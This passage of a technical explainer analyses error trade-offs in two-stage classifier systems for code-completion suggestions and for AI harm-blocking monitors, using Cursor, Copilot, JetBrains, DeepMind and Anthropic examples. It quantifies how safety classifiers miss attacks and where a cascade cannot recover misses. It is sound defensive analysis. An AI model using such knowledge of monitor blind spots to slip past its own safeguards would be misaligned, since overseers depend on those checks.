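Cursor similarly uses training to control when its completion model, Tab, suggests nothing. Jackson and colleagues considered adding a separate filter like early Copilot's. But Tab already has a detailed internal representation of the code, and they wanted to use it for this decision too.

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Tab's output is partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Cursor records which suggestions users accept and reject, assigns the rewards, and adjusts the model. With the illustrative rewards above, the model's average reward is highest when it makes only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Nobody has to calculate that chance or set a threshold on it. Cursor's actual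 reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, which should counter some of the bias towards short ones.

The randomness probably also helps reveal false negatives. An ordinary filter collects no evidence about whether people wanted the suggestions it blocks. If a model sometimes makes suggestions in doubtful cases, people's responses keep providing that evidence.

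The drawback is that training needs a constant supply of fresh data. The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their responses. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has since used live data to train Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, with a cycle of about five hours. The company warns that training on stale data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company with far fewer users would struggle to collect enough data this quickly.

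In September 2025, Cursor announced that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions (a hypothetical figure), the number they didn't accept would have fallen from 700 to about 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed.

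The new model may still have shown nothing in some cases where the old one helped, and made up for this with better suggestions elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues also don't report how long the accepted suggestions were or how much of the code users kept, so their result doesn't answer the objection to acceptance as a measure.

Copilot's 2026 model also learned when to stay silent, but from a large language model acting as a judge. If the reference answer for a training example is "no edit", any suggestion fails. If the reference contains an edit, a suggestion needs a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 from the judge, while silence needs only 0.5. The Copilot team found that being lenient towards silence in ambiguous cases produced models that did better with real users. This approach doesn't require a new release for every update, but it works only if the judge's scores match users' preferences.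 To improve the match, the team revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds, comparing its verdicts with recorded acceptances and rejections.

Both approaches build the balance between the two errors into the model. Changing that balance generally means retraining the model, whereas the operator of a separate filter can change the threshold.

### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

In harm blocking, a false negative is a missed attack and a false positive is a false alarm. The cost-ratio rule still holds, but the score here is the chance of harm, and the system blocks a request when the score is *above* the threshold. If one missed attack is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. As in code completion, the worse a false negative is, the lower the threshold should be.

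Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for Google DeepMind's Gemini classifiers by minimising a weighted average of error rates:

| Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary traffic, such as everyday coding and chat | 50 |
| Missed attacks | 5 |
| False alarms on lookalikes, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened | 2 |

They explain that attacks are very rare, that the classifier should almost never flag ordinary requests, and that occasionally flagging a lookalike is acceptable. They chose thresholds using data that contained only ordinary requests and attacks, so the weight of 2 didn't affect the threshold, only the overall score they later used to compare classifiers.

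With weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks, one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten of missed attacks. Suppose one threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and misses 15% of attacks, while a lower one flags 0.5% and misses 10%. The first has a weighted total of 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 15 = 80, and the second has 50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10 = 75, so the lower threshold is better.

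Google DeepMind weights the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. The two rates are shares of very different numbers of requests, so this does not make a single false alarm ten times as bad as a single missed attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests. One percentage point of false alarms is 9,999 flagged requests, and ten percentage points of missed attacks is 10 attacks. These count as equally bad under the weights, so one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

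In general, the number of false alarms that equal one missed attack is

(weight on missed attacks ÷ weight on false alarms) × (ordinary requests ÷ attacks)

The same weights therefore imply very different values depending on how common attacks are.

| Share of requests that are attacks | False alarms that equal one missed attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |
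| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |

The team didn't derive its weights from an estimate of the harm that an attack does. It first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the classifiers missed too many, and raised the weight to 5. For the probe that the team chose for further experiments (a probe is a small classifier that reads the large model's internal activity), the change had these effects on short prompts:

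| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% |

In the hypothetical million requests, the higher weight would catch about eight more attacks but add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. That is a good trade if a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, as the weight of 5 implies, but a bad one if it is only as bad as 200, as the weight of 1 implies. Some operators may find it easier to judge a concrete trade like this one than to put a value on a missed attack.

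The low weight on lookalikes is also easy to misread. If one harmless request in 1,000 were a lookalike, weights of 2 and 50 would make flagging one lookalike about 40 times as bad as flagging one ordinary request, the opposite of what the team seems to have intended. A lookalike counts as the less serious false alarm only if lookalikes make up more than about 4% of harmless requests.

A first-stage classifier that escalates requests to a second stage can use a much lower threshold than one that blocks requests on its own, because a false alarm that the second stage clears adds only some computation and a short delay.

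## How the errors of two stages combine

A second stage can correct only some of the first stage's mistakes, and which ones it can correct depends on how the operator connects the two stages.

### Three ways to connect two classifiers

In code completion, a suggestion has to pass both the trigger and the filter. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains use this arrangement.

| Trigger score | Filter score | Result |
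|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | None | The large model never runs |
| At or above threshold | Below threshold | The suggestion exists but stays hidden |
| At or above threshold | At or above threshold | The suggestion appears |

In systems that block harm, the first stage often can only clear an exchange or escalate it, as in the system Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic.

| First-stage score | Second-stage score | Result |
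|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | None | The user gets the answer |
| At or above threshold | Below threshold | The user gets the answer |
| At or above threshold | At or above threshold | The system blocks the answer |

In both tables, a case gets the positive verdict ("show" in code completion, "block" in harm blocking) only if both scores are high. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, laboratories widely use the same rule to confirm HIV and hepatitis B and C, giving a second test only to people who test positive on the first. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because one negative result makes the overall result negative. The same arithmetic therefore applies to useful suggestions lost in code completion and harmful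 exchanges missed in harm blocking.

In the remaining arrangement, the first stage decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes only the cases in between to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a probe as the first stage and a large language model as the second.

| Probe score | Result |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The probe clears the request |
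| Between the thresholds | The language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | The probe flags the request |

If the operator raises the upper threshold above any possible score, the probe can no longer flag anything by itself and can only clear or escalate. If the two thresholds meet, the language model never runs.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a similar design for code completion. Their first model estimates the chance that a suggestion will be accepted before the large model runs. If the estimate is close enough to 0% or 100%, the system relies on it. Otherwise, the large model generates a suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it. They measure closeness with entropy, which is 1 bit for an estimate of 50% and falls to zero as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. With a limit of 0.47 bits, for example, the first model would decide whenever its estimate was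 below about 10% or above about 90%.

Only scores at the low end of this scale save a generation. At the high end, the system still has to generate the suggestion and skips only the second check. It probably skips that check rarely, because programmers in the team's data accepted only about a fifth of suggestions and the first model is a weak predictor. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the first model scores the accepted one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model, which also uses the suggestion as input, does so about 80% of the time.

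### Mistakes that the second stage can't repair

| Arrangement | Final mistakes | Mistakes the second stage can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and filter | Blocking a request that would have produced a useful suggestion | Generating an unwanted suggestion |
| Clear or escalate | Clearing a harmful exchange | Escalating a harmless exchange |
| Decide or defer | Clearing an attack, or flagging a harmless request, without deferring it | None, but the second stage decides all the doubtful cases in the middle |

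Mistakes that a later stage can't correct limit how well the whole system can perform. If a trigger blocks 10% of useful suggestions, the system loses at least 10% of them, however good the filter is. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about medical tests. If the first test misses many people with a disease, a sensitive second test can't find them because they never take it.

Some of these mistakes are less final than they appear in the table. A programmer who wanted a suggestion that was hidden may get one at the next keystroke, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that overrides the decision to hide. In Anthropic's system, the first stage keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer, so it can clear the first paragraph and still escalate after the second, although the user may already have the first by then.

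### The total loss when either stage may block

Suppose programmers would welcome 1,000 of the suggestions that a tool could make. The trigger blocks 80 of these, so it loses a share *a* of 8%. The filter then blocks 70 of the remaining 920, so it loses a share *b* of about 7.6%. Together they lose 150, or 15%. In general:

total share lost = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

The formula includes the factor (1 − *a*) because the filter can lose only what the trigger let through. Another way to write it is 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*), since a useful suggestion must pass both stages. In the example, 92% of useful suggestions pass the trigger and about 92.4% of those pass the filter, which leaves 85%.

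The formula is exact even if the two classifiers' mistakes are related, as long as *b* is the filter's loss rate on useful suggestions that passed the trigger. Suppose an engineer tests the filter by itself on all 1,000 useful suggestions and it blocks 100 of them, or 10%. Those 100 include 30 that the trigger also blocks. Using 10% for *b* gives a total loss of 17.2%, but the true figure is 15%. Some overlap is likely at JetBrains, because the filter can use all the information available to the trigger. If a programmer's typing speed leads one classifier to block a suggestion, it may well lead the other to block it too.

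*b* can therefore change when the operator moves the trigger's threshold, even if nobody touches the filter, so an engineer needs to measure it again for each trigger setting. This is fairly easy with logs from a period when neither classifier was active. The engineer scores every logged request with the trigger, discards those below its threshold, and measures the filter's losses on the rest. If the trigger was active, the logs contain no suggestions for the requests it blocked, so the engineer can't measure *a* from them. De Moor and colleagues turn off their existing classifiers when they collect training data for new ones, because the labels would otherwise be biased.

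Medical researchers have the same problem when people who test negative never have the definitive examination. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) gives a hypothetical example with two scans for lung cancer, in which patients have a biopsy unless both scans are negative. Researchers then can't calculate what share of cancers either scan detects, because they don't know how many of the patients without a biopsy have cancer.

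For a system that can only clear or escalate, *a* is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage clears, and *b* is the share of escalated harmful exchanges that the second stage clears. The formula needs a small change if the first stage can also flag cases by itself:

share of attacks missed = share cleared by the first stage + share deferred × second stage's miss rate on deferred attacks

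Suppose the first stage receives 1,000 attacks. It clears 40, flags 660 and defers 300 to the second stage, which misses 60 of them. The system misses 100 attacks in total, or 10%. Because the second stage doesn't review anything the first stage flagged, it can't mistakenly clear any of the 660 attacks, but it also can't clear harmless requests that the first stage flagged by mistake.

Deferring more cases to the second stage reduces errors only where that stage is more accurate than the first. Kramár and colleagues found that deferring fewer than 10% of cases to a language model gave a lower weighted error than using the language model for every case. Deferring more than the best rate increased the error, but the margins of error were wide, so that rate is uncertain.

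### Viola and Jones's face detector

The product rule for chains of classifiers goes back to a face detector from 2001. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, searched an image by examining small windows at every position and many sizes. Each window went through a series of classifiers, which they called a cascade. A stage could reject the window for good or pass it to the next stage, and the detector reported a face only if the window passed them all. For a cascade of *K* stages:

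share of faces detected = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₖ

share of non-faces reported as faces = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

Here *d* is the share of faces that a stage passes and *f* is the share of non-faces it passes. Viola and Jones define both rates "on the examples that get through to it", the same condition that applies to *b*. With two stages, the share of faces missed is 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂, the same formula as for a trigger and a filter.

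Their example has ten stages, each of which passes 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces. The cascade detects 0.99¹⁰ of the faces, or about 90%, and wrongly reports 0.30¹⁰ of the non-faces, or about 6 in a million. Viola and Jones say in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that a typical image contains about 50,000 windows. One stage alone would therefore report about 15,000 false faces per image, while all ten together would report about one false face in every three images. The share of faces missed rises only from 1% with one stage to 9.6% with ten.

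The 30% is harder to achieve in later stages, because the non-faces that reach them are the ones that most resemble faces. Viola and Jones therefore trained later stages on non-faces that the earlier ones had wrongly passed. They set each stage's threshold by testing the whole cascade up to that point on separate images and lowering the threshold until the cascade detected enough faces. Testing the stages together accounts for any overlap in their mistakes, so nobody has to estimate it.

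Lowering a threshold is a crude way to make a stage miss fewer faces, because training has already chosen features that minimise both kinds of error. Viola and Jones later changed the training to count a missed face as several times worse than a false alarm. At a detection rate of 91%, a full cascade trained this way produced about half as many false alarms as one trained with the weighting applied only at the start.

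Cascades work best when the target is rare, because they save time only on cases they reject early. Suppose each of the ten stages computes 20 features. With the rates in the example, an average non-face is rejected after 1.4 stages and needs about 29 features, while an average face passes through nearly all ten stages and needs about 191. Real images have at most a few dozen faces among their 50,000 windows, so the average is about 29 features per window, compared with 200 for a single classifier that always computes every feature. If half the windows contained faces, the average would be about 110. Viola and Jones compared a ten-stage cascade with a single 200-feature classifier and found that the cascade was nearly ten times as fast, with similar accuracy.

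In harm blocking, as in face detection, the target is so rare that almost all of the second stage's work comes from the first stage's false alarms. The target is less rare in code completion, where even a perfect trigger at JetBrains would have to run the large model for about a tenth of requests.

### When both stages miss the same cases

Engineers often know only the stand-alone miss rates, because they tested each classifier separately. The total miss rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of cases that both classifiers miss. That share is between zero and the smaller rate, so the total is between the larger rate and the sum of the two (or 100%, if the sum is higher). Broemeling, citing the statistician Margaret Pepe, states the upper limit as a minimum detection rate. If two tests detect 95% and 90% of cases, requiring both to be positive still detects at least 95 + 90 − 100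 = 85%.

Suppose a first stage misses 5% of harmful exchanges and a second, tested alone, misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage clears 50 and escalates 950.

| How the misses relate | Missed by both when tested separately | Escalated exchanges that the second stage misses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 50 | 50 of 950 (5.3%) | 100 (10%) |
| Independent | 5 | 95 of 950 (10%) | 145 (14.5%) |
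| No overlap | 0 | 100 of 950 (10.5%) | 150 (15%) |

"Independent" means that the second stage is equally likely to miss a harmful exchange whether or not the first stage misses it. The combined miss rate is then only half a percentage point lower than in the worst case. When both stages' miss rates are small, their sum is therefore a sensible cautious estimate, though the true figure can be much lower if both stages miss many of the same exchanges.

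*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, adds a covariance term to the product of the two detection rates to account for overlap in the tests' misses. In the harm-blocking example, the product is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The covariance can raise this by up to 4.5 percentage points if the misses coincide, or lower it by up to 0.5 points if they don't.

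Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms. Suppose a system blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, and the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges while the second, by itself, flags 1%. If the first stage also flags every harmless exchange that the second flags, the system wrongly blocks 1% of harmless exchanges. If the two stages' false alarms are independent, it blocks 0.05%, and if they never coincide, it blocks none. The ideal pair for such a system would miss the same harmful exchanges but raise false alarms on different harmless ones.

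Fanshawe and colleagues report data on both effects from 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer. The first test missed one cancer and gave 129 false alarms, and the second missed two and gave 111. The table compares the combined results with those expected from these rates if the errors were independent.

| | Predicted if independent | Observed |
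|---|---|---|
| **Both tests must be positive** | | |
| Cancers missed | 2.8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 11 | 63 |
| **Either test may be positive** | | |
| Cancers missed | 0.2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 229 | 177 |

The first test missed one cancer, and the second missed that cancer and one other. Ten cancers are too few for a firm conclusion about misses, but the false alarms are better evidence because 1,299 patients had no cancer. Requiring two positive results left almost six times as many false alarms as would be expected if the tests' errors were independent. Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, but the errors of two classifiers with similar inputs and training data could also overlap to a lesser degree.

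### Averaging the two scores

When both stages have to flag an exchange, a low score from either one clears it. The system therefore misses every harmful exchange that either stage misses, so it misses more when the stages miss different ones. Averaging the scores makes such differences useful, because a high score from one classifier can make up for a low score from the other.

The production version of Anthropic's system combines the two approaches. Its first stage is a probe, and its second is a separate language model trained as a classifier. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A logit is a score before it is converted to a number between 0 and 1, like the total *z* in early Copilot's trigger. A logit of zero converts to 0.5. The table applies these weights to three invented harmful exchanges, with every blocking threshold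 set at a logit of zero.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | If both must flag | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 | Missed | +0.8, blocked |
| B | +3 | −1 | Missed | +1.2, blocked |
| C | −1 | −1 | Missed | −1.0, missed |

Averaging the scores catches A and B because only one classifier missed each of them. It can't catch C, which both missed. Averaging can also add false alarms. It would block a harmless exchange with the same scores as B, which would get through if both classifiers had to flag it.

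A fair test of averaging must therefore hold the false-alarm rate constant. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting each classifier, and each pair, to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Averaging the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and it helped much more than averaging two language-model classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of the two language models, which may be because the probe reads the protected model's internal activity, whereas the language models read the text. The team chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks it tested them on, which probably made the results look slightly better, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

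In production, averaging helps only if the probe escalates the exchange. With an escalation threshold of −2, all three exchanges in the table would reach the classifier. If the system then used only the classifier's score, it would catch A but miss B, while the average catches both. Suppose the probe scores another harmful exchange at −4 and the classifier would have scored it at +9. The average would be +1.85, high enough to block the exchange, but the system never calculates it because the probe has already cleared the exchange.

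## How to divide a fixed error budget between trigger and filter

In a code completion tool, the trigger and the filter can each block a useful suggestion, so an operator who wants to limit these losses has to set both thresholds together. The error budget is the largest share of useful suggestions that the two classifiers may block in total. In this section, a "false negative" is a useful suggestion that either classifier blocks.

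Suppose the budget is 10% and the tool has 1,000 occasions to make a suggestion. The suggestion would be useful on 80 of them, about the rate in JetBrains' Kotlin data, so the two classifiers may lose eight useful suggestions in total. If the trigger loses four, 76 reach the filter, which may lose another four.

| Trigger loses | Filter may lose | Filter's permitted loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 10% |
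| 2 of 80 | 6 of 78 | 7.7% |
| 4 of 80 | 4 of 76 | 5.3% |
| 6 of 80 | 2 of 74 | 2.7% |
| 8 of 80 | 0 of 72 | 0% |

The programmer loses eight useful suggestions in every row, but the rows differ in how many generations and distractions they avoid.

The simplest choice is an equal split. Cesare and Manduchi (2011), in *The ROC-Boost Design Algorithm for Asymmetric Classification*, describe the usual version for a cascade of *N* stages, where each stage's target pass rate is the *N*th root of the overall target. To keep 90% of useful suggestions with two stages, each stage must pass √0.9, or 94.9%, of the useful suggestions that reach it. This is close to the middle row of the table. The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores how accurate each classifier is and how much benefit its blocks bring.

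### What each classifier gains

When the trigger blocks a request, the operator avoids running the large model. If the suggestion would have been unwanted, the programmer may also avoid a distraction. When the filter blocks a suggestion, the large model has already run, so the only possible gain is avoiding a distraction.

Tightening the trigger often spares the programmer fewer unwanted suggestions than it blocks, because the filter would have hidden many of them anyway. Suppose an operator tightens the trigger until it blocks one more useful suggestion and 40 more unwanted ones. If the filter would have hidden 30 of those unwanted suggestions, the programmer sees only 10 fewer, and blocking the other 30 saves only the computation needed to generate them. If the operator instead tightened the filter until it hid one more useful suggestion, it might hide 25 more unwanted ones.

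| For one more useful suggestion lost | Generations saved | Fewer unwanted suggestions on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the trigger | 41 | 10 |
| Tighten the filter | 0 | 25 |

If showing a user an unwanted suggestion is as bad as running *c* generations, allocating the next loss to the trigger is worth 41 + 10*c*, and allocating it to the filter is worth 25*c*. These are equal when *c* is about 2.7, so the next loss should go to the trigger below that value and to the filter above it.

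An operator who can't quantify the harm of distraction can instead fix either the number of generations or the number of unwanted suggestions shown. For example, if the servers can handle 700 generations per 1,000 requests, the operator can look for the split that results in the fewest unwanted suggestions shown within that limit.

### The best split

At the best split, losing one more useful suggestion brings the same benefit at either stage. If it brought more benefit at the trigger, the operator could tighten the trigger enough to lose one more, loosen the filter enough to recover one, and increase the total benefit while losing the same number of useful suggestions.

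In symbols, let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the total saving when the trigger loses *x* useful suggestions and the filter loses *y*, with *x* + *y* fixed at the budget. The condition is

∂*S*/∂*x* = ∂*S*/∂*y*

The one exception is that if one stage gains more at every possible split, it should get the whole budget. The condition also reliably identifies the best split only if returns diminish, meaning that each further loss at a stage gains less than the one before.

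The next table gives invented results for the five splits, assuming that every suggestion arrives in time. The last three columns give the total cost in generations for three values of *c*, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

| Trigger loses | Filter loses | Generations | Unwanted suggestions shown | Total, *c* = 1 | Total, *c* = 5 | Total, *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1,000 | 220 | 1,220 | 2,100 | 5,400 |
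| 2 | 6 | 800 | 225 | 1,025 | 1,925 | **5,300** |
| 4 | 4 | 680 | 240 | 920 | **1,880** | 5,480 |
| 6 | 2 | 600 | 275 | **875** | 1,975 | 6,100 |
| 8 | 0 | 550 | 350 | 900 | 2,300 | 7,550 |

With *c* = 5, raising the trigger's share from two losses to four saves 120 generations and adds 15 unwanted suggestions, which count as much as 75 generations. Raising it to six saves only 80 more generations and adds 35 unwanted suggestions, which count as much as 175. The trigger should get less of the budget when distraction matters more, and none of it at *c* = 50.

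With only two thresholds, an engineer can find the best split by trying every trigger setting, making the filter as strict as the remaining budget allows each time, and comparing the results. Longer cascades need a quicker method. Hewlett Packard's patent *Classifier performance* describes one that changes one stage's threshold slightly at each step. When tightening, it picks the stage that loses the fewest true positives for each false positive removed. This rule follows the same logic as the equal-gain condition, but it considers only errors, not compute. A general optimisation method then refines the result.

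The patent also warns that tuning each stage separately may not give the best thresholds for the whole cascade. Luo's *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers* tested two ways of setting all the thresholds together on Viola and Jones's face detector, and one greatly improved the detector's performance.

### Leaving a margin for chance

A split that just meets the budget on past data may exceed it on new data. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for search engines, where one stage picks candidate documents and another ranks them. It sets one error limit for the first stage and another for the final result. Ranking takes too much computation if the first stage passes every document, but if that stage drops too many relevant ones, no setting of the second stage can meet the final limit. Similarly, a trigger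 that loses nine of the 80 useful suggestions has already exceeded a 10% budget.

One of their methods sets the first stage's threshold so that, in a sample of *n* examples, the number of losses is at most

(*n* + 1) × limit − 1

If the trigger's limit is 5% and the sample contains 80 useful suggestions, the formula gives 81 × 0.05 − 1 = 3.05, so the trigger may lose three of them instead of four, which is 5% of 80. With 8,000 useful suggestions, it may lose 399 instead of 400. The guarantee covers the average loss rate and assumes that the examples are independent, but suggestions from the same coding session are not. The method guarantees the limit for the final result only as the sample becomes very large, unless the engineer sets the two thresholds on separate data.

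Small samples may also explain some uneven results in research on cascades, which send a question to a small language model first and pass it to a larger one if the small one is unsure. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) asked whether only the last model should be able to decline a question, or earlier ones too. An early refusal is like a trigger's block, because it saves the cost of running the larger model on questions it would often have declined anyway.

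In one example, the small models decline 7.5% of questions, and the large model would have declined four-fifths of those anyway. Costs fall by about 7%, while the share of questions declined rises from 30% to 31.5%.

In tests on six benchmarks, early refusals cut costs by 13.0% on average and errors by 5.0%, but raised the refusal rate by 4.1%. A combined measure of all three improved by 2.2%. The gains were largest where computing costs mattered and refusals carried a small penalty, as expected from the equal-gain condition.

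Results varied widely between pairs of models. The combined cost fell by 24% for one pair on a summarising task and rose by 12% for another on maths problems. With perfect tuning, an early threshold shouldn't raise the combined cost, because it can be set so low that the small model never declines. Zellinger and colleagues tuned the thresholds on only about 300 examples, which may be why the cost sometimes rose. An operator who tunes a trigger and filter on a small log runs the same risk.

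### How quickly a trigger's returns fall

*Don't Complete It!* tests a trigger without a filter, and its results show that returns can diminish sharply. The researchers cut Java and Python functions at random points and had two code models, CodeGen2 and StarCoder, write the next ten tokens. They trained small classifiers to predict, from the preceding code alone, how closely the output would match the original.

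Two of the researchers then judged about 380 completions for each combination of model and language, and counted a completion as useful if it matched the original or did the same job. The best trigger was a small transformer that needed only about a thousandth as much computation as generating a completion.

Its best result, quoted earlier, was 97.4% of blocks correct when blocking 20% of requests, which it achieved in two of the four combinations. The false-negative rates can be calculated from the share of useful completions in each.

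| Code model and language | Useful completions | Useful completions lost when the trigger blocks 20% | Useful completions lost when it blocks 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2, Python | 25.3% | 5.2% | 32% |
| CodeGen2, Java | 30.8% | 1.7% | 23% |
| StarCoder, Python | 22.5% | 2.3% | 28% |
| StarCoder, Java | 31.1% | 5.1% | 20% |

These rates are rough. The 1.7% for CodeGen2 and Java comes from two lost completions out of about 117 useful ones, so a few cases turning out differently would change it a lot.

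Based on the average results for the four combinations, about 274 of 1,000 requests would produce a useful completion.

| Requests blocked | Useful completions lost | Unwanted completions avoided | Unwanted avoided per useful lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 76 |
| Next 100 | 8.5 | 91.5 | 11 |
| Next 300 | 59.5 | 240.5 | 4 |

A 10% budget would allow the loss of 27 useful completions. Blocking the first 200 requests loses about ten of these and prevents 190 unwanted completions. After that, the trigger prevents only about four unwanted completions, on average, for each useful one it loses. A filter could well prevent more unwanted completions for the remaining 17 losses.

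A trigger can work without seeing the output because some requests contain too little information for any model to answer well. In a separate sample, the researchers looked for causes in the code preceding 200 unhelpful Copilot completions. In 180 cases, the completion depended on other code in the project, and in 155 the code didn't make the programmer's intention clear. Meaningless names were a factor in 94. But the researchers looked for these patterns only where Copilot had failed, so we can't tell from the counts how often Copilot succeeds despite them.

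Al Awad and colleagues tested their behaviour-based trigger on 464 past suggestions. With a threshold of 0.10, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. It therefore blocked about 53 rejected suggestions for each accepted one, a far better ratio than in the second row of the table above. However, the 3.5% is only about three suggestions. The data also came mostly from nine regular users, who probably appear in both the training and test sets, which could make the trigger look more accurate than it would be with new users.

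### Microsoft's Copilot logs

Mozannar and colleagues tested both stages together on two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. The logs cover 4,749 coding sessions. Programmers accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions they were shown, or 19.9%, although the paper reports 21.4%. The acceptance rate was 22.5% in the fifth of the data that the team set aside for testing.

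The team used boosted trees for both models, but only the second model has information about the suggestion. The paper compares them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of positives a classifier lets through against the share of negatives it lets through, at every threshold. AUC is also the chance that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

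Of the five suggestions in the first section, for example, the programmer would have accepted those scoring 0.12, 0.50 and 0.80 and rejected those scoring 0.05 and 0.20. There are six ways to pair an accepted suggestion with a rejected one, and the accepted one scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The first model's AUC is 0.631 and the second's is 0.795, reported in the last section as 63% and 80%. A model that used only Copilot's confidence in the suggestion and the suggestion's length reached 0.71, so those two features were more informative than all of the first model's inputs combined. However, AUC covers all thresholds, and an operator with a small error budget will use only those that block few useful suggestions. A trigger with a low AUC may still be good at identifying a small group of requests that are very unlikely to produce a useful suggestion.

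When both models make decisions, the paper's system hides 25.3% of suggestions, including 12.9% that it never generates. Programmers would have rejected 94.7% of the hidden suggestions. When Copilot generates every suggestion and the second model alone decides which to hide, the system hides 52.9%, and programmers would have rejected 91.3% of those.

The formula from the second section gives the false-negative rates:

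- Both models: 0.253 × 0.053 ÷ 0.225 = 6.0%
- Second model only: 0.529 × 0.087 ÷ 0.225 = 20.5%

For every 1,000 suggestions that Copilot originally showed, the two settings compare as follows.

| | Both models | Second model only |
|---|---|---|
| Never generated | 129 | 0 |
| Hidden in total | 253 | 529 |
| Useful suggestions lost, out of 225 | 13 | 46 |
| Unwanted suggestions shown, out of 775 | 535 | 292 |
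| Acceptance rate | 28.3% | 38.0% |

Under a 10% budget, only the first setting is allowed. The second shows far fewer unwanted suggestions but loses more than three times as many useful ones. Because the settings differ both in total loss and in how much they rely on the trigger, comparing them can't show how much of a given budget the trigger should get. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 13 lost suggestions the trigger blocked.

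Mozannar and colleagues set a minimum for the share of hidden suggestions that users would have rejected, but this doesn't keep the loss of useful suggestions constant either. A system that just meets a 95% minimum loses 2.2% of useful suggestions if it hides 10% of all suggestions, and 8.9% if it hides 40%.

### Recalculating the acceptance rate

The 38.0% in the table is lower than the 45.6% that the paper gives for the same setting. The paper's calculation is

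22.5 × (1 − 0.529 × 0.087) ÷ 0.471 = 45.6%

The product 0.529 × 0.087 is 4.6%, the share of *all* suggestions that were useful but hidden. The formula instead removes 4.6% of the *accepted* suggestions. Out of 1,000 suggestions, it takes away about 10 acceptances when it should take away 46. The correct calculation subtracts the lost acceptances directly:

(22.5 − 4.6) ÷ 0.471 = 38.0%

Hiding 52.9% of suggestions would therefore raise the acceptance rate by 15.5 percentage points, not 23.1. The same mistake affects the setting that uses both models. The paper's summary gives a rise of 7.2 points there, but the corrected rise is 5.8. The team expected its 23.1-point figure to be an overestimate, but gave no reason that would account for this error.

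The correction matters most for strict filters. The formula understates lost acceptances by a factor of more than four in both settings, but a strict filter loses more acceptances, so the absolute error is larger.

### JetBrains' offline comparison

De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains came closer to testing how to divide the budget. They fixed the overall false-negative rate, varied how many generations the trigger prevented, and gave the filter the rest of the budget. Their evaluation data cover four languages. A separate set of Kotlin data from JetBrains staff also includes the code around the cursor. The last row below is an estimate from the other figures.

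| | Kotlin | Python | PHP | C# | Kotlin with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4,200 | 11,900 | 12,500 | 9,700 | 98 |
| Generations | 61,000 | 122,000 | 178,000 | 125,000 | 28,000 |
| Negatives per positive, trigger | 11.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Negatives per positive, filter | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
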